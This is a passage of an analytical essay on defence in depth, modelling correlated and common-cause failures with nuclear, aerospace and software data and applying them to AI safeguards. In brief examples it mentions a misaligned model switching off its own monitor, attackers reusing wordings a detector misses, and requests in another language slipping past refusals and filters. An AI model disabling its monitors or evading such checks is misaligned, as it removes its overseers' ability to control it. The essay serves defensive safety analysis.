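The product model and the scalar model look very different, but under independence they are the same. Suppose a funder spends xᵢ on barrier i, and each unit of money cuts that barrier's failure probability by the same proportion. The barrier then fails with probability e^(−kᵢxᵢ). With no money it doesn't exist, and so it always "fails". If the barriers are independent, the multiplication rule gives

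joint failure = e^(−k₁x₁) × e^(−k₂x₂) × … × e^(−kₙxₙ) = e^(−(k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ)).

The sum in the last exponent is S, the total amount of safety in the scalar model, which gives risk as e^(−S). Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, which is what chemical engineers do when they add up credits. One credit is a tenfold reduction in risk, or 2.30 units of S.

The equivalence requires only that the barriers fail independently and that money spent on one doesn't change how often another fails. If barrier i fails with probability pᵢ, it contributes −ln(pᵢ) to S, regardless of how quickly money improves the barrier.

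With constant rates, splitting the earlier budget of 6 units evenly between two barriers gives less protection than putting it all into one. One of the two barriers fails 22% of the time and the other 41%, so both fail together 9.1% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a single barrier that gets the whole budget. Defence in depth is therefore not valuable in itself, and the argument for having more than one barrier comes from diminishing returns rather than independence.

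Without independence, the two pictures come apart. For two barriers, the general formula is

−ln(joint failure) = −ln P(A fails) − ln P(B fails | A fails).

This is still a sum, but its last term depends on A as well as B. If B fails in 80% of the cases where A fails, instead of 41%, the even split leaves a risk of about 18%, while a funder who adds the two barriers' separate scores still expects 9.1%.

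### Backups and requirements

The multiplication rule applies only to backups, where one success is enough. Many safety measures are requirements instead, which means that all of them have to work. If n requirements fail independently, the probability that something goes wrong is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If three independent barriers each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. That is the system's failure rate when any one barrier is enough to keep it safe, but if the system needs all three to work, it fails about 27% of the time.

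Physical security has the same structure. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the layers around a nuclear site aren't independent, because they detect or delay an intruder and so depend on somebody to respond. A tall fence and a good alarm won't stop a theft if no guards come.

Monitoring an AI system works in a similar way. Suppose a developer has a monitor that flags dangerous actions, staff who review the flags, and a mechanism for shutting the system down. These make up one barrier because all three must work, though a diagram might show them as three layers of defence. If the monitor misses an action, the staff have nothing to review, and if they dismiss the flag, nobody uses the shutdown mechanism. If each step independently fails 10% of the time, the barrier fails about 27% of the time. Adding a second, independent monitor that is just as good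 would cut missed actions from 10% to 1%, but the barrier would still fail about 20% of the time because of the other two steps.

Safety training can be a backup to this whole chain, since a system that never attempts the dangerous action doesn't need to be stopped. If the training fails 10% of the time, independently of the monitoring, the combined risk is 2.7%. A developer can tell whether a measure is a backup or a link in the chain by asking whether it would still prevent the catastrophe if everything else had failed, as the training would and the reviewers would not.

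Whether barriers are backups or requirements affects what a funder should pay for. For backups, halving any failure probability halves the risk. For requirements, halving the largest failure probability reduces the risk most. If two independent requirements fail 20% and 2% of the time, the risk that at least one fails is 21.6%. Halving the larger figure reduces that risk to 11.8%, but halving the smaller one only reduces it to 20.8%.

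Both structures can also arise when an attacker makes repeated attempts. Barak notes that someone seeking dangerous help from a model needs to get past its refusals only once, but has to escape detection on every query. Suppose the model wrongly answers 1% of dangerous requests and a detector catches just 5% of them. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, but only a 0.6% chance of never being caught. Even a poor detector is therefore useful, provided somebody investigates before the attacker can use the answer. But the attempts may not be independent, because an attacker who finds a wording that the detector can't recognise can reuse it on every query.

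## How one cause can defeat several barriers

When one cause defeats several barriers, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If a developer used only English examples both to train a model to refuse and to build its output filter, a harmful request in Welsh might get past both. The nuclear industry has had mathematical models of common-cause failures since the 1980s, because one such failure can disable a whole set of backups at once.

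### Root causes and coupling factors

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a common-cause failure as having two parts, a shared root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause explains why any one component fails. The coupling factor is a feature, such as a shared design, supplier or training process, that exposes several components to that cause.

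Suppose a technician misreads the instructions and fits the wrong seal to a pump. That mistake is the root cause, and by itself it disables one pump. If the same technician also services the backup pump, both get the wrong seal and fail. The shared technician is the coupling factor. The plant can address the root cause by writing clearer instructions, or the coupling factor by assigning the pumps to different technicians. Using two technicians raises the chance that at least one pump gets the wrong seal, since either person can make the mistake, but it makes it much less likely that both pumps do.

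A common-cause failure is different from a spreading failure, in which one failure causes the next. If three pumps share a load and one stops, the extra work may burn out the other two, though pumps with more spare capacity would survive. With the Welsh request, the failure of the model's training does not cause the filter to fail. If a badly trained model switched off its own monitor, that would be a spreading failure.

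Spreading failures and common-cause failures both break independence, but they need different remedies. To stop a failure from spreading, the developer has to put the monitor out of the model's reach. That does not help with a common-cause failure like the Welsh request, which calls for a filter built from different examples.

### The beta factor

The simplest model of common-cause failure starts with n identical barriers that each fail with probability p. A fraction β of each barrier's failures, the beta factor, comes from a cause that disables all the barriers at once. The rest arise separately in each barrier. The shared cause therefore strikes with probability βp, and a barrier fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p. All n barriers fail together if the shared cause strikes or if every one of them happens to fail separately:

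joint failure = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

The formula double-counts the rare occasions when both things happen, which hardly matters when p is small. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1 it gives these results:

| Number of barriers | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure with β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The second barrier is still well worth having, but the third helps much less than it would under independence, and the fourth does almost nothing. Adding identical barriers can't bring the risk below βp, which is 1% here, because the shared cause disables all of them. In the units of the scalar model, S can't exceed −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. A chemical engineer who gave each of the four barriers one credit would count four credits when the set is worth just under two.

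To lower the floor, the funder has to make the shared cause rarer or expose fewer barriers to it. Whether this is the best use of money depends on how many barriers already exist. With two barriers, halving β to 0.05 reduces joint failure to 1.40%, but adding a third barrier instead reduces it to 1.07%. With three barriers, halving β reduces joint failure to 0.59%, while adding a fourth barrier reduces it only to 1.01%, so halving β is the better choice if the prices are similar.

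Because β is a ratio, it can change even if the shared cause stays the same. Suppose engineers halve the failures that arise separately in each barrier. Each barrier then fails 5.5% of the time instead of 10%, but the shared cause is just as common, so β rises from 0.10 to 0.18 and the floor stays at 1%. An analyst who kept using the old β would put the floor at 0.55%.

When the barriers differ, it is easier to use the shared-cause probability, γ, directly. For identical barriers, γ equals βp. If A and B fail from separate causes with probabilities a and b, their joint failure probability is about γ + ab. In the funder's unfavourable case, A failed on 100 of 1,000 occasions, B on 300, and both on 80. A shared cause that occurs on about 74 of the 1,000 occasions would explain this. It would account for about 74% of A's failures but only a quarter of B's, so A and B would have very different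 beta factors.

### Alpha factors

In a group of three or more barriers, a cause may defeat two and spare the third. The beta factor can't represent this, so nuclear analysts often use alpha factors instead. As O’Connor and Mosleh explain in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, αk is the fraction of failure events in a group of m components in which exactly k of them fail:

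αk = nk / (n1 + n2 + … + nm),

where nk is the number of events that disabled k components.

Alpha factors count events, while the beta factor counts the failures of a component. Suppose that pairs of pumps have had 100 failure events, of which 95 disabled one pump and 5 disabled both. Then α2 is 0.05. But there were 105 pump failures in total, and 10 of them happened in double events, so β is 10/105, or about 0.095. For a pair, the general relation is

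β = 2α2 / (α1 + 2α2).

Somebody who used α2 as if it were β would therefore underestimate the floor by almost half.

Suppose that in a group of three pumps, 90 events disabled one pump, 8 disabled two and 2 disabled all three. Of the 112 pump failures, 22 occurred in events that disabled more than one pump, but only 6 in events that disabled all three. An analyst who used 22/112 as the beta factor would assume that every shared failure disabled all three pumps, and would overestimate how often a shared cause does so by a factor of more than three.

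The numbers also depend on how the plant tests its equipment. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, compared two schedules. In one, staff test every component in the group together. In the other, they stagger the tests to keep backup power available, and if one generator fails, they check the others too. With two generators, a fault in one has a single chance to be found in each staggered cycle, at that generator's own test, while a condition that disables both has two chances because either test can reveal it. The records therefore overrepresent double failures, and the analyst has to count each one as half.

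The records for emergency diesel generators contained one event in which two failed to start and about 145 single failures. This makes α2 about 0.68% if the tests were simultaneous and 0.34% after the correction for staggered tests. US plants stagger the tests of these generators, but for many other components the industry's records don't show which schedule applied. A developer who tests each AI safeguard on a different set of requests has a worse problem, because the results contain no joint failures to count.

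An average alpha factor also does not show what the components have in common. O'Connor and Mosleh object that such models treat all components in a group as alike and assume that every cause can reach all of them. They propose estimating each coupling factor separately, and illustrate this with invented figures for three pumps. Pumps 1 and 2 share a room and a maintenance team, while pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure.

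| Origin of the failure | Share of pump failures | Chance that a second exposed pump also fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surroundings | 50% | 5.7% |
| Maintenance | 35% | 3% |
| Installation | 15% | 0.7% |

For pumps 1 and 2, the fraction of failures that disable both is 0.5 × 5.7% + 0.35 × 3%, or about 3.9%. For pumps 1 and 3, it is 0.15 × 0.7%, or about 0.1%. O'Connor and Mosleh can therefore give a plant credit for moving a pump to another room, which isn't possible with an ordinary alpha factor. However, their method requires somebody to decide what caused each failure.

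### Correlation between two checkers

It may be impossible to list the causes that two barriers share, but their errors can still be counted. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of AI models that judge the same claims. If the two checkers accept false claims with probabilities p1 and p2, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

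joint failure = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

ρ is the error correlation, which is 0 under independence and at most 1. The first term is the ordinary product, and the second is the amount the correlation adds.

Even without knowing ρ, one can limit the answer from the error rates alone:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ joint failure ≤ min(p1, p2).

The two checkers can't fail together more often than the better one fails. If their error rates add up to more than 100%, some of their errors must overlap. With error rates of 10% and 5%, they could fail together anywhere from 0% to 5% of the time, and the figure is 0.5% if their errors are independent.

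The same limits apply to ρ. With error rates of 10% and 5%, ρ can't exceed 0.69, because even if the worse checker shares all of the better one's errors, it also makes others. At these error rates, a correlation of 0.6, which might look moderate, means that the worse checker misses 88% of the errors that the better one makes. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report ρ as a fraction of its maximum.

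Small correlations matter most when failures are rare. In the beta factor example, each barrier fails 10% of the time and both fail together 1.81% of the time. Their correlation is 0.09, and they fail together 1.8 times as often as independent barriers would. If each failed 1% of the time with the same correlation, joint failure would be about 10 times as common as under independence. At 0.1% each, it would be about 90 times as common. An error correlation that is tolerable between two crude filters could therefore account for nearly all of the risk that remains after two very good ones.

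When errors are common, accuracy can matter more than correlation. Suppose two checkers each err 10% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both then fail together 3.7% of the time. Replacing the second checker with one less similar to the first, which halves the correlation but errs 20% of the time, raises this to 3.8%, so the extra diversity doesn't help. Gorbett and colleagues warn about this trade-off.

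### Cases that are hard for everyone

Errors can be correlated even if the people who built the barriers never met or shared any tools. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proves this for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Engineers were interested in such programs for uses like flight control, because running several copies of one program gives no protection against its bugs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that a program that has failed on some input will fail on it again until somebody fixes the fault. When the program will fail is uncertain because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive.

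Eckhardt and Lee imagined the whole population of programmers who might write the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of them whose program would fail on it. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. If the engineers pick two programmers at random, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)², because the two choices are independent. Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

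The first term is the product of the two failure probabilities. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the probability that both programs fail is higher than the product. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each have a 0.4 probability of landing tails under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

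The effect can be much larger for reliable programs. For lack of data, Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population in which every programmer handles 98.98% of inputs correctly, and only one in ten fails on the hardest inputs. A single program then fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, roughly 145 times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates. This happens because any input on which one program fails must be one of the rare hard ones. The second program fails on 2.9% of the inputs on which the first fails, compared with 0.02% of all inputs.

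Eckhardt and Lee mainly studied programs that vote, where the majority decides. With their assumed figures, 17 programs are needed to push the failure probability below one in a billion, while a calculation that assumes the programs fail independently gives five. Extra voters can even do harm, because if more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on that input. An extra barrier can't do this kind of harm, since only one barrier has to succeed.

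The theorem is about averages over the choice of programmers. Two particular programs may fail on completely different inputs, and so fail together less often than independent programs would. Experiments, the best known by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, suggest that this is not the usual outcome. Littlewood and colleagues consider it untenable to assume that separately written programs fail independently.

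The beta factor model is an extreme case of varying difficulty, in which some cases defeat every barrier and all the others are equally hard. A milder pattern can produce the same failure rates for two barriers. Suppose that half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and that each barrier fails on 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones. Each barrier then fails 10% of the time overall, and two fail together 1.81% of the time, as they did with β = 0.1. But adding a third barrier reduces joint failure to 0.34%, compared with 1.07% in the beta factor model. So measurements on two barriers can't show whether joint failure has a floor, even though how much a third barrier helps depends on it.

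### Methods that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed a single θ for everybody, so an input that is hard for one team is just as hard for every other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If the teams use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θA and θB, and

joint failure = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

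The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be zero or negative. Suppose the cases that are easy for A are hard for B, and vice versa, with the same failure rates of 1% and 19% as before. Each barrier still fails 10% of the time, but they fail together only 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.19% of the time, less than a fifth of the 1% that independence would give.

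A designer can therefore hope for something better than independence. Littlewood reached a similar conclusion for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, where the operating environment takes the place of the input. Components of the same type tend to fail together if some environments are harder on them than others, but deliberately different components could in theory fail together less often than independent ones.

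For a funder, paying for separate teams is therefore different from paying for different methods. Keeping teams apart stops them from copying each other's mistakes, but they may still make the same mistakes because the problem itself makes those mistakes likely. A different method helps only if its hard cases are different, and someone has to check that they are.

Testing can also reduce diversity, even as it makes each program more reliable. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models this trade-off. If two teams use the same tests, both remove the faults that those tests reveal and keep the ones that the tests miss. Two AI safeguards tuned on the same benchmark could likewise end up with the same blind spots. Each safeguard would be better than before, and the pair would probably be better too, though by less than their separate scores suggest.

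### Not knowing how hard alignment is

The same mathematics applies when people are unsure how hard the whole problem is. Suppose alignment is either easy or hard, with even odds. Three techniques each fail 1% of the time if it is easy and 50% of the time if it is hard, and in either case they fail independently of each other. Averaged over the two possibilities, each technique fails 25.5% of the time. Multiplying the averages gives 0.255³, or 1.7%. The correct calculation multiplies within each possible world first and averages afterwards:

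(0.01³ + 0.5³) / 2 = 6.3%.

The risk is almost four times the product of the averages. The failures are linked because each one is evidence that alignment is hard. After one technique fails, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 98%, and the probability that the next technique fails rises from 25.5% to 49%.

A funder who gives even odds to alignment being hard or easy should act on the 6.3% figure, even if the dependence between the techniques exists only in people's beliefs. Somebody who knew that alignment was hard would multiply 50% three times and get 12.5%, while somebody who knew that it was easy would get 0.0001%. Both would be right to treat the techniques as independent. Neither 6.3% nor 1.7% is the risk in either world, but of the two, only 6.3% is consistent with the funder's own beliefs.

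The dependence seems to lie in beliefs, but it comes from a fact about the world that affects every technique. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, difficulty varies from one input to the next, so a long record of failures would show the correlation. In this example, the difficulty of alignment is the same on every occasion. A record from either world would therefore show three techniques failing independently, and we could identify the world only from their individual failure rates.

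This changes the risk over a series of occasions. Suppose a catastrophe could happen on any of ten occasions, but only if all three techniques fail on that occasion. If the difficulty were drawn independently each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 48%. If the difficulty is the same every time, the chance is 37%, because in the easy world all ten occasions are almost certainly safe. The expected number of catastrophes is the same in both cases, but with a constant difficulty they are concentrated in the hard world.

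A study that established how hard alignment is would also remove the dependence, without improving any of the techniques. The risk would still be 6.3% before the results came in. The study would be valuable because a developer could delay a system or spend more on safety if alignment turned out to be hard, and avoid the expense if it turned out to be easy.

Using different methods can help here too, if alignment might be hard in more than one way. In one possible world, people can't judge the work of very capable systems, which makes human feedback less reliable. In another, researchers can't identify a network's goals from its internal activity, which makes representation engineering less reliable. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, and each technique fails 50% of the time in its bad world and 1% of the time in the other. If the techniques fail independently within each world, they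 fail together 0.5% of the time. If they shared the same bad world, they would fail together 12.5% of the time.

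## Joint failures recorded in engineered systems

Engineers have to estimate beta and alpha factors from records of actual equipment failures. Such records are hard to collect because a plant with good backups rarely loses all of them at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore pools failure reports from commercial nuclear plants across the country in a database that goes back to 1980.

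### How analysts find common-cause failures

Plants report failed equipment to an industry database and send the NRC separate reports on significant events. Analysts read both and look for common-cause failures. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, list four conditions that an event has to meet:

- Two or more components in the same system of the same plant fail or deteriorate.
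- They do so close enough together in time to put the system's job in doubt.
- A single cause is responsible, and a coupling factor exposes other components in the group to it.
- The cause is not the failure of some other equipment that the components rely on.

The last condition limits the database to shared causes that analysts' model of the plant doesn't show separately. If two pumps stop because their shared power line fails, the failure would normally be excluded, because analysts would include the line in the model as its own component.

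Of the 405 common-cause events between 1997 and 2020, only 69 were complete, meaning that every component in the group failed outright, close together in time and definitely from the same cause. In the others, some components survived or merely deteriorated, or the link between the failures was uncertain. Analysts give these events fractional weights. For example, three pumps that have all deteriorated might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure.

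Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, write that two analysts review every event, a risk analyst compares the results with experience, and outside experts do a final review. They still describe the coding as a matter of engineering judgement, since two analysts can interpret the same report differently.

### Alpha factors for nuclear plants

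Ma and Kvarfordt give average alpha factors for all types of equipment. The table shows the share of failure events in which every component in the group fails.

| Components in the group | Data from 1991–2005 | Data from 1997–2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (α2) | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 (α3) | 0.87% | 0.47% |
| 4 (α4) | 0.46% | 0.25% |

So when something goes wrong in a pair of components, both fail about one time in 50, on the newer figures.

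All three alpha factors roughly halved, but the estimates depend heavily on which years analysts include. Ma and colleagues list earlier α2 values of 4.1% for 1991–2005, 2.6% for 1991–2007 and 1.7% for 1995–2005. Two more years of data could hardly lower a 15-year average by more than a third, because even with no double failures in those years, the total number of failure events would have had to grow by more than half. The counting method probably changed too.

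The figures for larger groups depend on less evidence. In the 1995–2005 data, only two groups of four failed completely. To get a usable estimate, analysts converted partial failures from groups of other sizes and fitted a curve to the complete ones. This gave them the equivalent of about 16 complete failures of a group of four, most of them extrapolated. They used a similar method for the newer figures.

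Common-cause events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, while complete ones fell from five a year to one every two years. Alpha factors are ratios, so they don't have to fall at the same rate.

α2 also varies widely between types of equipment. Between 2006 and 2020, motor-driven pumps had about 340 independent failures to start and only four common-cause events, which gives an α2 of 1.1%. The highest α2 is 15%, for extreme conditions blocking travelling screens, the moving meshes that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. This makes sense, since debris that blocks one screen is likely to reach the next one too.

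Some equipment has almost no failure data. Only five US plants have two or more turbine-driven pumps for auxiliary feedwater, which removes heat if the main supply fails. None of these pumps failed to start between 2006 and 2020, alone or together, so their published α2 of 2.1% is just the average for all equipment.

Ma and Kvarfordt's update was still the latest in July 2026. That month, Ma, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that the next update was due that year, with data from 2011 to 2025. They also warned that common-cause events are becoming so rare that analysts may need a new method to make useful estimates from them.

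### What a third and fourth component add

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations* (Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 1998) gives the formulas for turning alpha factors into probabilities. Suppose a component fails once in every 100 demands (occasions when the plant needs it to work). If the plant staggers its tests, a shared cause disables a whole group of m such components with probability αm × 0.01.

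For a pair, this is 0.0205 × 0.01, or about 205 times in a million demands. Both components also fail separately on about 96 occasions in a million, so the pair fails about 300 times in a million, or 3 times in 10,000. The same calculation for larger groups, including combinations of shared and separate failures, gives these results:

| Number of components | Joint failures per million demands if independent | Joint failures per million demands with the nuclear alpha factors |
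| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 26 |

If failures were independent, each extra component would divide the risk by 100. With the nuclear figures, the second component divides it by 33, the third by six and the fourth by two. A designer who assumed independence would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of three for two components and more than 2,000 for four.

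If the plant tests all the components together, the formulas give about 490, 140 and 99 joint failures per million for two, three and four components. Adding the fourth component then removes only about 30% of the risk that remains with three.

Groups of three and four components still fail less often than the minimum of 200 times in a million that a beta factor of 2% would imply, because in the nuclear data a cause that disables two components often leaves a third working. But the figures for three and four components depend on the extrapolation described above, so they are weak evidence about how much a fifth or sixth would help.

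For blocked travelling screens, α4 is 2.5%. If each screen failed once in 100 demands, all four would fail together about as often as both components in an average pair. That is poor protection from four screens, and better weather forecasts or a different water source might help more than a fifth screen.

### Which causes reach several components

Design problems, which in this database include manufacturing and installation errors, cause more common-cause events than anything else. But when Ma and Kvarfordt count only complete events, the environment, human error and design cause similar numbers, with the environment slightly ahead. Design is also the most common coupling factor, followed by maintenance and the environment. Among complete events since 2006, the most common was a shared environment.

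These are counts of events, and a cause can be frequent without being especially likely to spread. Ma, Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated alpha factors separately for each cause. The factors are two to three times the general average for environmental causes, 40–80% above it for design, and about half of it for faults inside a component, such as wear. A bearing usually wears out alone, whereas hot air or dirty water can affect every machine it reaches.

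Analysts also record which defence could have prevented each event. Better maintenance is the most common, both for all events and for complete ones. Diversity, such as buying pumps from another manufacturer, comes fourth for all events and third for complete ones, and two different pumps can still fail together if the same team neglects both. Closer monitoring, which includes more inspections and staff training, ranks above diversity on both lists.

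### Oil and gas

The oil and gas industry long had little data of its own on common-cause failures, and its beta factors came mostly from expert judgement and figures from the nuclear industry. To replace them, the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reports the results for dangerous failures that automatic checks didn't detect and that people found only when they tested the equipment or needed it.

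| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Number in common-cause events | Earlier beta factor | New beta factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

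The new beta factors are two to four times as high as the old ones. For two shutdown valves that each fail once in 100 demands, the calculated chance of joint failure rises from about 6 in 10,000 to about 13 in 10,000. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier reliability calculations may have been too optimistic.

Some raw shares are higher still, with common-cause events accounting for 24% of the shutdown valve failures and 52% of the fire damper failures. But an event that disables three valves on a large platform may not disable the two that back each other up, which is a reason to set the beta factor below the raw share.

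The installations also differed greatly, with some having no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment and others having an excessive number. An average beta factor could therefore be badly wrong for any one of them, and Hauge and colleagues provide checklists for adjusting it to local conditions. The industry's reference work, PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), has since updated its beta factors using more operating experience.

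### The reactor trip breakers at Salem

Two events in 1983 show how a shared cause can go unnoticed. At the Salem 1 nuclear plant in New Jersey, the electric power that held the control rods above the reactor core passed through two circuit breakers in series. If either opened, the rods would drop and shut down the reactor, so each breaker was a barrier against a failure to shut down.

On 22 February, during a startup at 20% power, falling water levels in the steam generators triggered an automatic shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators shut down the reactor by hand about three seconds later, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of the two events. Investigators examining the reasons for the manual shutdown missed the breaker failures. Three days later both breakers failed again, and 25 seconds passed before operators shut down the reactor. Investigators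 discovered the first breaker failures only after this second event.

In both breakers, a latch had jammed in the device that responds to the automatic signal. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The plant had serviced the breakers a month earlier, after a similar breaker failed at its sister reactor, Salem 2. An NRC evaluation found that the work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety and not needing quality review. The NRC had warned plants about closely related problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981.

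The automatic signal worked by cutting the current to one coil in each breaker. The manual control also sent current to a coil in a second device, which is why it worked. The two breakers shared the same weakness, and only the second device in each provided diversity.

The NRC estimated that in normal conditions the first breaker fails 0.15% of the time, and that when it does, the second fails 19% of the time. The chance of both failing is therefore about 3 in 10,000, compared with 2 in a million if the failures were independent. For the actual events, when both breakers failed, the NRC put the chance of damage to the reactor core at 0.23% each time, assuming that operators fail to shut the reactor down by hand 10% of the time.

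Afterwards the NRC required reactors from two manufacturers, Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox, to connect the second device to the automatic signal. It also told all plants to test their different shutdown mechanisms independently. At a meeting about the NRC task force's report, W. Kerr asked how an extra mechanism would address a problem caused by poor maintenance and management. A careless maintenance team could neglect both devices, so the extra one makes joint failure less likely only if the same neglect doesn't disable it. Testing each device separately can show whether it does.

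### Ariane 5's identical backup

At Salem the shared cause developed as parts wore out, but a design fault can be present in every copy from the start. When the Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996, it had two units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, both units shut down. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

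*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the inquiry board's report (Lions, 1996), traces the failure to a software conversion of a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The value exceeded 32,767, the largest number the new format could hold, so the conversion failed and the active inertial reference unit stopped. The backup unit had stopped 72 milliseconds (one data cycle) earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error message from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

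The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal velocity much faster. The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off and was still running only because of a requirement for Ariane 4. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, and believed their values could not get too large.

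Engineers had designed each unit to shut down if it detected an error, because they assumed errors would come from random hardware faults, which a healthy backup could handle. Lions calls both units "still healthy" when they shut down. The backup might have saved the rocket from a random fault in one unit, but for this error the beta factor was effectively 1, and a third or fourth copy would have shut down too.

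At Salem the regulator reduced the breakers' exposure to a shared cause, while the European Space Agency tried to remove the cause itself. In its statement *Ariane 501* (1996), the agency promised to switch off the unnecessary calculation after lift-off, stop the units from shutting down when they detected a fault, and test them on realistic flight paths. None of these measures gave the backup different software. A simulation with Ariane 5's flight path would have exposed the fault before launch, so removing the fault would have been easy. Diversity is more useful against faults that nobody knows how to test for.

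### Programs written separately

An obvious fix for Ariane 5's problem is to have a different team write the backup's software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested how well this works in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities, without communicating, each wrote their own version of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The program had to check 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and combine the answers.

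Every program had to pass 200 test cases before the team ran it on a million random ones. A program counted as failing on a case if any part of its output differed from that of a reference program. The programs failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The team later found that a few kinds of fault, mostly in geometric calculations, accounted for most of the coincident failures.

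Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, with the original specification and the same number of tests. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 cases. On the million random cases, 27 of these 48 programs made no mistakes, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

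Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 understates how closely the failures were linked, because the worst program accounts for most of the expected coincidences. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 coincident failures, compared with about 3 expected under independence. The Python programs also had 419, as did the Rust programs.

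The published counts are all consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 cases. Ron and colleagues traced the faults in most of the faulty programs to two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

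Using different languages did little to prevent this mistake. Ron and colleagues found that in 81 of 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs had at least one failure, the two failed on exactly the same cases. Programs from different coding tools often had identical failures too, although none of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the first tests failed later.

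Ron and colleagues then combined the programs in groups of three and took each group's majority vote. Across all 17,296 possible groups, the average fell from 387 failures per million cases for a single program to 131. They call this strong evidence that combining programs from coding agents is useful. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced the average further, to about 0.3.

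Much of the improvement also comes from outvoting the single worst program. Excluding that program, the average works out to about 173 failures for one program and 123 for a group of three, a reduction of 29%, compared with 66% when it is included. The median number of failures was zero both with and without voting.

A majority vote needs two correct programs out of three, whereas a set of barriers needs only one to succeed. The counts also make it possible to estimate how the programs would have done as barriers:

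| Arrangement | Average failures per million cases | Average if the programs failed independently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One program | 387 | 387 |
| Three programs, majority wrong | 131 | 0.3 |
| Two programs, both wrong | 57 | 0.1 |
| Three programs, all wrong | 20 | less than 0.001 |

A second program would therefore have failed on about 15% of the cases where the first one failed, compared with 0.04% of all cases, so it would still have removed about 85% of the failures. A third would have cut the remainder by almost two-thirds, because most of the programs didn't make the mistake about circles. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this pattern when some cases are hard for everyone but not impossible.

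The experiment covers only one task, with one program from each combination of tool, model and language. The models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest. Their successors may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining mistakes wouldn't necessarily be independent.

### How far the figures carry over to alignment

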